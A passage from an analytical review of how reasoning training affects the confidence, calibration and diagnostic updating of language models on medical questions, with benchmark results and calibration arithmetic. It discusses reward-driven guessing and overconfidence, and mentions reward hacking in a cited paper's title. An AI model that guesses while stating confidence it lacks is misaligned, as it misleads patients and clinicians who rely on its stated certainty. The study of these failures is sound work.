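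In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open general-purpose model, with GRPO on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on AIME24, the 2024 problems from a difficult American school competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also rose, from 27.5% to 42.5%, but the model was close to certain of nearly every answer and still got more than half of them wrong.

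In their explanation, the expected reward on a question equals the total probability that the model gives to correct responses. If the model puts 70% on the right option and 30% on a wrong one, moving any of that 30% to the right option raises the expected reward, which is highest when the wrong option has no probability left. A 70–30 split is therefore never the best policy, even when it accurately reflects how uncertain the evidence in the question is.

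Ma and colleagues go further and claim that any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. Their appendix supports only a weaker result, because any spread of probability over correct responses earns the same reward. The weaker result is enough for multiple-choice questions, where all correct responses contain the same answer letter.

Ma and colleagues argue that near-certainty spreads beyond the questions a model has learned to answer correctly, where it does no harm. A network's outputs change smoothly as its input changes, so a question that resembles a training question gets a similarly confident answer, even when the correct answer is completely different. For example, training might make a model almost certain that nitrofurantoin is the right drug for the woman who is 22 weeks pregnant. The model could then be almost as certain for a woman at 39 weeks, when doctors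 avoid the drug, because the two descriptions differ by only one number.

This explanation concerns token probability, the confidence researchers compute from the probabilities a model gives to the words it generates. Stated confidence, the number a model writes when asked how confident it is, could rise less directly. GRPO normally applies one advantage to every token in a response, so if phrases like "I'm certain" appear more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, those phrases also become more probable and may then appear in wrong answers.

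Ma and colleagues report an overconfidence score that averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, counting only the cases where confidence is higher. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this score rose from 0.312 to 0.362 when confidence was measured by token probability, but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 when the model stated its confidence. They do not specify which measure the rise from 0.88 to 0.98 refers to, but it is probably token probability, because the overconfidence figures they quote alongside it match that measure. Patients see the stated confidence but not the token probabilities, so this paired test is weak support for the claim that accuracy-only training makes models sound more overconfident.

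The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. An average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% imply an average gap of at least 0.55, but the results table gives 0.37 for token probability on AIME24. The direction of the change is plausible, and the theory predicts it, but its size needs replication.

None of this evidence comes from medicine. Ma and colleagues tested mathematics and code, and AIME answers are whole numbers, so a blind guess is almost never right. Training on medical questions with four options, where a blind guess is right about a quarter of the time, could raise confidence by more or by less.

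### Guessing that predates the reward

Models guess before any reinforcement learning, so accuracy-only training can't be the original source of guessing. Kalai and colleagues trace the origin to pretraining. They show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones, and that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that true-or-false task. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models make few mistakes on facts that appear repeatedly, such as the capitals of countries. By analogy, a pretrained model should be more reliable on the usual dose of a common antibiotic than on a side effect that appears in one case report.

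A wrong answer can therefore come from missing knowledge, from an incentive to guess, or from both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them experimentally.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, only continues patterns of text and has no representation of what it knows, so rewarding it for admitting uncertainty can't teach it when to abstain. They think only an external system can prevent hallucination, and they offer one that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks unsupported answers. Their case is mostly conceptual, and an effective external checker wouldn't show that incentives have no effect.

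The SimpleQA results in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this view. Without special instructions, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, which is about 43% of those it answered. When the prompt told it to guess if unsure, it declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right. The gain of 5.8 percentage points implies that it got roughly 9% of the additional questions right. Its abstentions were therefore concentrated on questions it was likely to get wrong, which wouldn't have been possible for a model with no information about its own reliability.

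### Uncertainty that remains inside the model

If models carry such information, accuracy-only training might change their outputs while leaving the information intact. Ma and colleagues measured how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. After GRPO, this fell modestly for token probability, from 0.796 to 0.749, while for stated confidence it fell from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance. Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar in one of their logic tasks. After training had taught the model to give the unverified response almost everywhere, a simple classifier could still recover the true answer from the model's internal activity.

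This objection has some merit because it suggests that the damage may be repairable. A hospital with access to token probabilities could use them to decide which answers to withhold. The objection is less reassuring for a patient using a chatbot, who sees only the text.

### Whether later training can restore hedging

Accuracy-only training is often one of several stages, so a later stage might restore abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues began their mathematics runs with a short round of ordinary reinforcement learning, then added a penalty for errors. At the highest penalty, the model abstained on 34% of problems. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding "I don't know" also raised abstention on MedMCQA.

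But the same method failed on open-ended questions, mainly because the starting model said "I don't know" too rarely for reinforcement learning to pick it up. A reward can only strengthen responses that the model produces. If earlier training has reduced "I don't know" to one response in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses will contain one. Later training can restore abstention, but a medical model released straight after accuracy-only training doesn't get it. The longer the accuracy-only stage runs, the more likely developers are to need to show the model examples of abstaining first.

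### Guessing is the right policy in an exam

A stronger objection is that the model has learned nothing wrong. MedQA questions have a correct option and no penalty for errors, so a student who left blanks would give up marks that guessing could earn. On this view, guessing is a problem only if the model also does it with patients instead of saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues make a similar distinction when they observe that people guess more in exams than in everyday life, whereas language models are always in "exam mode".

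Guessing learned on MedQA does harm only if it transfers beyond exams, so more guessing on MedQA is not evidence of harm. The expected-reward argument does not show whether the habit transfers. A model might learn only to choose a letter when it sees a list of options, or it might learn to always commit to an answer. Exam training gives it little reason to prefer the narrower habit, because the training seldom or never includes a case where committing is a mistake. Tests that remove the correct option, or replace it with "none of the above", check which habit a model has learned more directly than ordinary exam scores do.

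One indirect way to study transfer is to tell models that the stakes have changed and see whether they behave differently. The eleven models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested barely changed their behaviour, even on MedQA and even at a penalty of 100. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) did abstain more as the stated reward for abstaining rose. Ignorance may be easier to recognize on SimpleQA's obscure facts than on a clinical vignette, and some of the models were newer. But even these four abstained too little. Under scoring equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, each did worse than a model that answered nothing. Patients describing their symptoms rarely state a penalty, so a medical model would have to infer the stakes.

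## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The threshold rule for when to answer depends on calibration. Measuring calibration is also the most direct way to test the claim that reasoning training makes medical models overconfident.

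### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total.

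Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives 100 at 60% and gets 60 right. The gap is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. The ECE doesn't depend on the direction of the gap. If the model had got all 100 right in the first bin, the ECE would still be 0.05, but the model would be underconfident there instead of overconfident.

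A second model also gets 140 of the 200 right but gives 70% confidence every time, so its ECE is zero. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives right and wrong answers identical scores. Such scores are useless for deciding which answers to trust. With the earlier values for a patient on land (+1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one, −0.2 for a referral), the second model's confidence never reaches the 0.76 threshold for answering, so it refers all 200 patients, for a total of −40. The first model has a worse ECE but is more useful, because it answers the 100 questions it is 90% sure of, which score 80 − 80 = 0, and refers the rest, for a total of −20.

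Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5.

The Brier score averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome. A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so confident mistakes are expensive. A model gets its lowest expected score by reporting its true probability, but the score also depends on how hard the questions are and how much the model knows. A model that guesses blindly among four options and always reports 25% scores 0.1875, which beats both models in the example:

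| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% or 60% | 70% | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| Always says 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Guesses blindly, always says 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the blind guesser as a baseline for fifteen commercial models on 200 non-medical questions. Five of the fifteen did worse.

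Near-constant confidence also occurs in practice. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of images of children's wrists. Its average confidence was 90.0 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Which of two models looks better can also depend on the measure. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on blistering diseases of the mouth. Their Brier scores for the chosen diagnosis were nearly the same, 0.104 and 0.109, but Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083. Claude probably understated its confidence, since it rated 112 of its 200 answers as low or moderate confidence. That would make its percentages misleading, though they could still help a doctor decide which cases to check first.

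### Asking, token probabilities and repeated samples

Besides stated confidence and token probability, researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and seeing how often its answers agree.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec et al., 2025) compared two measures of confidence in nine models answering 2,522 MedQA questions: the confidence each model stated, from 0 to 100, and the token probability of the letter it chose. The models typically stated a confidence between 90 and 100, usually in multiples of five. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probability did better for every model, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87. When Llama 3.1-70B's token probability was above its best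 cutoff, 96% of its answers were right, compared with 59% below it. For stated confidence, 82% were right above the best cutoff and 58% below it.

Token probabilities were still too high overall, so they were better for ranking answers than for predicting accuracy. They are also unavailable for some products, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

None of the nine was a reasoning model, and the probability of the answer letter is a poor measure of a reasoning model's confidence. If a chain of thought alternates between two drugs before concluding that the answer is nitrofurantoin (option E), the letter E is nearly certain to follow, however much doubt came before. Its probability then mostly shows that the letter matches the reasoning, which could still be wrong.

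Repeated sampling avoids this problem because the model writes a new chain of thought each time. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties, sampling ten answers to each question. Semantic entropy, which here means how widely the answers were spread over the options, was the best measure overall. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC on common specialties was 0.84 with semantic entropy and 0.66 with average token probability. The drawbacks are that the model must generate ten answers to each question and may make the same mistake in all ten.

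Testoni and Calixto also tested a method for reasoning models that needs less computation. It uses the length of a single chain of thought, the number of self-directed questions in it, and the number of times "Wait" appears. They fitted a simple regression to 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the AUROC was 0.79, not far below that of ten samples. The ECE was only 0.014, compared with 0.051 for semantic entropy, but this comparison favours the regression because it was fitted to answers already marked as correct or incorrect.

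Longer reasoning predicted more errors in both reasoning models tested. With the other two features held fixed, more uses of the word "wait" predicted a wrong answer from DeepSeek-R1-70B but a right one from s1.1-32B, so visible hesitation may not mean the same thing in every model.

### Commercial models on medical questions

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered and explained its choice. The researchers then gave it the question and its answer in a second prompt and asked it to score its confidence from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

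| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it always gave 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies and does not appear in the paper. A model that is right 91.1% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.089. High accuracy therefore limits how high an overconfident model's ECE can be. Gemini 2.5's ECE is almost exactly what it would have been if the model had given 100% confidence every time. GPT-5-nano, the least accurate of the six, improved on that baseline by more than GPT-5 did.

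These results count against the claim that reasoning models are always worse calibrated than ordinary ones, since GPT-5, a reasoning model, has half the ECE of GPT-4o, which is not one. But they don't show that reasoning improves calibration either. Gemini 2.5 also reasons before answering and did little better than GPT-4o. The best-calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably answered without its optional extended reasoning mode, because Boie and colleagues used default settings, which leave that mode off.

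Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the two models differ in many other ways. Boie and colleagues add that vendors may train their models to use a 0–100 scale differently. They never asked the models for a probability, so a score of 80 might mean "fairly sure" rather than an 80% chance of being right.

Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Part of any ECE score is noise. With only 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% confidence every time would still have an average ECE of about 0.02, and more if its answers were spread over several bins. But noise of this size is too small to explain the whole range.

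Boie and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong. A model with 80% stated confidence that is right 90% of the time has the same ECE, but it is underconfident.

Other product comparisons had mixed results. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* tested reasoning models on real cases of hip impingement, where the bones of the hip joint rub together. GPT-5's confidence rose with its accuracy, while Grok-4's was only weakly related to it. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave high confidence to wrong conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mid-scale confidence ratings even when it was right, the opposite of the overconfidence that Boie and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart tracings, Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when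 it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong.

Results on models from the second half of 2026 are scarce. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested GPT Sol, GPT Luna and other models on 135 triage decisions. Its version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible action, so the scores are higher than those above. Spreading the probability evenly scores 0.750. GPT Sol (0.632) and GPT Luna (0.667) did better than that, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.793) did worse. A system called Jev had the best Brier score, 0.610, although GPT Sol chose the right action more often. With so few decisions, small differences between models mean little. More generally, *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

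### Questions designed to defeat habitual reasoning

Most MedMCQA questions are familiar material for these models. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 questions in which the familiar answer is wrong. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, a common cause of bleeding in the brain. One option is a brain bleed, which is impossible because the patient is described as having no brain. Fifty-three of the questions include an option to seek more information.

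Five physicians averaged 66%, while two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored 52% and 48%. Asked about a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a specialized cuff that doesn't exist.

Kim and colleagues measured each model's confidence by the agreement among its 15 answers to each question, and found that both reasoning models were overconfident. Reasoning models can therefore be badly calibrated, despite what results on MedMCQA might suggest. But DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are not reasoning models, were also overconfident at 50% accuracy, and smaller non-reasoning models were even more overconfident, so the study gives little reason to blame reasoning training.

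Their method of measuring confidence may also have exaggerated the problem. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero, so that the model always picked its most probable token. To get variation, they changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. A model that gave one option a 55% probability and another 45% could have chosen the first in all 15 runs and looked certain.

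Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was "confidently correct" on 45% and "confidently incorrect" on 40%. "Confidently incorrect" means that at most four of the model's 15 answers to a question were right. The wrong answers could have been split among several options, so the model reliably failed these questions but was not necessarily sure of one wrong answer.

### Why difficulty changes the verdict

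Suppose a model gives 95% confidence on every question. It looks well calibrated on an exam where it gets 91% right, because it is overconfident by only 0.04, but the same model is overconfident by 0.43 on mARC-QA, where it gets 52% right. If confidence doesn't fall as questions get harder, the ECE mostly reflects the difficulty of the exam.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they gave the same models 254 clinical questions from a more conventional benchmark. Accuracy and Brier scores were far better than on mARC-QA. Difficulty may also explain some of the differences between specialties, since the models in the Boie study were both least accurate and worst calibrated in social and preventive medicine.

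The way researchers choose hard questions also affects how well calibrated a model appears. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. A benchmark made from the 100 it missed would show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. Kim and colleagues wrote their questions to exploit a suspected weakness instead of collecting known errors, but any benchmark built to make models fail will tend to make them look overconfident. An easy exam biases the result toward underconfidence.

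Neither result shows how a model will perform on a hospital's own patients, whose cases might be mostly routine with a few that resemble mARC-QA. The average ECE could be low even if confidence is worst calibrated on the cases where a doctor most needs a warning. Misleading context can also make confidence unreliable on ordinary cases. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers when the prompt contained a misleading cue from an authority.

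### Closer comparisons of reasoning and ordinary models

Testoni and Calixto's data allow something close to a paired comparison, because DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-70B by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they also tested. In an extra run at a temperature of 1, with confidence from semantic entropy, the two models had almost the same accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
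| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 77.4% | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.858 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7% | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.898 |

Reasoning training made calibration three times worse as measured by ECE, but it left the Brier score about the same and improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The extra error may be underconfidence, because a high temperature could have scattered the reasoning model's answers and made it look less sure than it should be. At the study's usual temperature of 0.6, DeepSeek-R1-70B's ECE was 0.051 on a subset of the questions. Testoni and Calixto note that both its accuracy and its calibration got worse at a temperature of 1.

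The fine-tuning also used written reasoning rather than an accuracy-only reward, so comparing this pair can't show the effect of that reward. The rise in confidence after GRPO training on mathematics is still the more direct evidence.

The results by specialty are also mixed. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the lowest average of ECE and Brier score in about half of the specialties. In paediatrics it was the most accurate model, at about 89%, but its Brier score was worse than that of Llama-3.1-70B, which was about 85% accurate. A more accurate model can therefore be less well calibrated within the same specialty. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best discrimination overall but was among the worst calibrated.

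ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran the same GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. More reasoning didn't appear to make confidence worse, but this comparison changes how long a trained model reasons, not how it was trained. The better Brier scores could also come from more right answers. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, the exact wording of books and facts that the model had no way of knowing, so the result may not carry over to medicine.

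### Medical images and correcting confidence afterwards

Models that answer questions about medical images have lower accuracy and larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on three sets of image questions, estimating confidence from 20 sampled answers. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated. Accuracy rose from 56% in the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 65% in the 32-billion-parameter version, but confidence also rose, from 86% to 95%. Prompting the models to write a chain of thought did not consistently help.

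Platt scaling, a much simpler correction, worked better. It fits an S-shaped curve to cases with known answers, then uses the curve to correct the model's raw confidence. On open-ended questions, it cut the average ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042. A hospital could do this without retraining the model if it had enough cases with known answers that resembled those of its own patients.

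However, Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve discrimination. On questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, InternVL3-8B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522 both before and after the correction. Its corrected percentages may be accurate on average, but like those of the model that always gives 70%, they are almost no help in telling which answers to trust.

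Changing how a model's answers rank by confidence requires new information. Byun and colleagues added a score based on how the model's answers changed when they slightly altered the image, since an answer that ignores the image is more likely to be wrong. This raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 percentage points, with larger gains on open-ended questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tries to improve stated confidence in two small image models, but reports that their confidence still could not meaningfully separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that need several steps of clinical reasoning. Lowering the models' confidence on those questions would make them less misleading but wouldn't help a doctor find the mistakes.

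## Diagnostic uncertainty: keeping several diagnoses open as findings arrive

A model's confidence in its top diagnosis doesn't show how it divides the remaining probability among other diagnoses. Suppose two models each give a 60% chance that a man's sudden chest pain is a heart attack. The first assigns the remaining 40% to a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The second spreads it over acid reflux, a strained muscle and several other minor complaints. The first model should recommend a scan before anyone gives the man a blood thinner, because the drug could kill him if his aorta is torn.

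Doctors call the list of conditions under consideration a differential diagnosis. When a new finding arrives, each probability on the list should move by the right amount, which Bayes' rule supplies:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how common the finding is when the diagnosis is true, divided by how common it is when the diagnosis is false. Suppose the pregnant woman with a bladder infection has a 10% chance that the infection has reached her kidneys, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a high fever is nine times as common with a kidney infection, a fever the next day would raise the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. Nitrites in her urine are a sign of bacteria, but if they are equally common in both infections, the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 10%.

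### The script concordance test

Medical schools test this kind of updating with the script concordance test. Each item has a short vignette, a hypothesis and a new finding. The test-taker rates how far the finding shifts the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). The woman's case could become an item:

- Vignette: she is 22 weeks pregnant, with a day of burning on urination and no fever.
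- Hypothesis: the infection has reached her kidneys.
- New finding: her urine contains nitrites.

Suppose seven of ten experts on a panel choose 0, two choose +1 and one chooses −1. In the usual scoring, each rating earns the number of experts who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular rating. So 0 earns 1 point, +1 earns 2/7 (0.29), −1 earns 1/7 (0.14), and −2 and +2 earn nothing. If the new finding were a high fever with pain over one kidney, most experts would probably choose +2, and a rating of 0 would earn little.

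The nitrites are a tempting mistake because they do support a urinary infection. They just don't help to locate it.

### McCoy's benchmark

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues turned these tests into a benchmark for language models. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), collects 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compares models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. GPT-4o scored 63.6% and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 58.5%, although o1-preview usually scores higher on medical benchmarks. The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

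The final version, published in *NEJM AI* later in 2025, tested ten models. A summary for clinicians, PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, lists five of the scores:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

The best model was a reasoning model, although the other three reasoning models in the table scored below GPT-4o. The errors are stronger evidence of a problem with reasoning models than the averages are. According to PcMED Project, the reasoning-tuned models overused the strongest ratings. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that about 30% of the questions contained an irrelevant finding, and that models treated these findings as significant about 90% of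 the time. McCoy told the newspaper that the newer reasoning models were especially prone to this mistake. According to ICT&Health's *Study* (2025), the models also tried to justify irrelevant findings instead of dismissing them. Such justifications could make a mistaken rating more persuasive.

An accuracy-only reward could encourage models to read meaning into irrelevant findings, because it never penalizes them for doing so in the chain of thought. McCoy instead points to fine-tuning for confident and helpful responses. Comparing products as different as o1-preview and GPT-4o can't separate the two causes.

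### Newer models, with and without reasoning

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar test from real emergency room notes and applies it to more recent models. In each of 194 cases, evidence arrives in steps. The model rates how each new finding affects a diagnosis and re-ranks the competing diagnoses. Two emergency physicians rated every step independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

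The main measure is a weighted kappa, which penalizes a rating more the further it is from the physicians' rating. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.676. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.662 without extended thinking and 0.652 with it. Extended thinking also made Claude's rankings less like the physicians', lowering the average correlation from 0.636 to 0.591.

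Claude gave 737 non-zero ratings with thinking and 418 without it. Its ratings and rankings also conflicted more often with thinking, for instance when it rated a diagnosis as more likely but moved it down the list. They were consistent in 87.4% of cases with thinking, compared with 97.1% without. This looks like the overreaction that McCoy described, but GPT-5.2 gave slightly fewer non-zero ratings in its thinking version (323) than in its ordinary one (354), so reasoning doesn't always make a model react to more findings. These comparisons are more closely matched than the one between o1-preview and GPT-4o, but they contrast two versions of a finished product, not one model before and after reasoning training.

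The models may know more medicine than the way they update their diagnoses suggests. When Mehandru and colleagues added a physician's explanation of why each finding did or did not matter, GPT-5.2 Thinking put the right diagnosis first in 85.6% of cases, up from 70.1%. The researchers concede that some of the gain may come from hints, since an explanation can draw attention to the right diagnosis.

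### Good judgement or agreement with a panel

A script concordance score measures agreement with experts. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) acknowledge in *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to writing the tests, that the link between high agreement and the best use of information is an inference.

Some evidence supports the inference that the test measures judgement. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) tested 155 people and found that average scores rose from 51.6 for students to 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for specialists. We would expect this pattern if the test measured judgement, but also if trainees gradually picked up the habits of their specialty, including the bad ones. If most of a panel overrates a popular symptom, a model that applies Bayes' rule correctly will lose points.

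Experts also disagree a lot. The two physicians in the emergency room study gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so a one-step difference from the consensus is weak evidence of bad judgement. The scale doesn't define "much more likely" as a particular change in probability, so a model could lose points for using +2 more freely than the panel does. The scoring can also reward caution without judgement. A model that answered 0 to everything would get full marks on most of the red herrings, plus part marks wherever a minority of the panel chose 0.

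These objections are weaker for the red herrings than for the overall scores, because researchers can count patients to check whether a finding is equally common with and without a disease. If it is, its likelihood ratio is 1, and scoring it +2 is a mistake regardless of the panel's opinion.

### Updating against what happened to patients

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used outcomes instead of a panel. They asked open models to estimate, at several points during 2,000 intensive care stays, the chance that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then altered the breathing measurements to see how the estimates of their main model, Qwen3-8B, changed.

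Neutral findings had no effect on the model's estimates, and redundant findings changed them by only 0.74 percentage points on average. This is the opposite of McCoy's result. The models and tasks differ, and a red herring in an exam may look more relevant than a neutral measurement in a patient record.

Qwen3-8B updated badly in other ways. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse raised its estimate by 45 points, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by only 26. The imbalance remained after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for the fact that a low estimate has less room to fall. The model also relied too much on its earlier estimates. Changing the earlier estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%, with the current findings held fixed, raised the new estimate by 26 points.

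Some reliance on an earlier estimate is reasonable, because the estimate may summarize findings missing from the current record. But when the model received its own genuine earlier estimates, its error increased in 46% of cases and decreased in 30%. Average error also rose in all eight models tested, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Qwen3-8B predicted who would need a ventilator barely better than chance (AUROC about 0.54), so its behavior may not carry over to a model that is good at the task.

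### Differential diagnosis in 21 models

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models answered select-all-that-apply questions at each stage of a case, from the differential diagnosis (the list of possible diagnoses) through tests to the final diagnosis and treatment. They failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but fewer than 40% of those on the final diagnosis, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

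An answer counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones, which is a strict standard for a list. If a model judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all eight right only 17% of the time (0.8^8), so its failure rate will be 83%. A final diagnosis usually involves fewer correct options, so the same quality of judgement could produce a much lower failure rate.

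Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on single answers, while clinicians preserve uncertainty. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model also fails if it makes the opposite mistake of listing one diagnosis too many, and the study had no clinicians for comparison. Models do far better under looser scoring. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an o1 model's differential included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases. However, a long list full of poor suggestions can still pass on that measure.

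The 21-model study introduced its own summary score, PrIME-LLM. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas as the corners of a pentagon and divides the pentagon's area by that of a perfect one. With the accuracies labelled a to e in order around the pentagon, this works out as

PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5.

A model with 80% accuracy in every area scores 0.64, and one with 88% scores 0.77. Multiplying accuracies widens the gaps between models even when each model is equally accurate in every area, which helps explain why the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 while overall accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The score also depends on the order of the corners. A model with 50% accuracy in two areas and 100% in the other three scores 0.65 if the weak areas are next to each other and 0.60 if they are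 not.

Models that Rao and colleagues classed as reasoning models averaged 0.76, and the others averaged 0.67. But the researchers left reasoning off wherever it was optional, so the reasoning group mixed models that always write a chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1, with models that ran without their extended reasoning, such as Claude 4.5 Opus. The group also contained most of the newest models. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps or harms a differential diagnosis.

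### ConfiDx and cases with too little evidence

Sometimes the findings can't support any definite diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ConfiDx, a set of models trained to recognize these cases and explain what is missing. The paper defines a diagnosis as uncertain when the available evidence does not satisfy the official criteria for the disease. For example, a note might point to acute liver failure but leave open whether the patient already had cirrhosis. The criteria for acute liver failure require that the patient did not, and without that information, the illness could instead be a sudden worsening of old cirrhosis.

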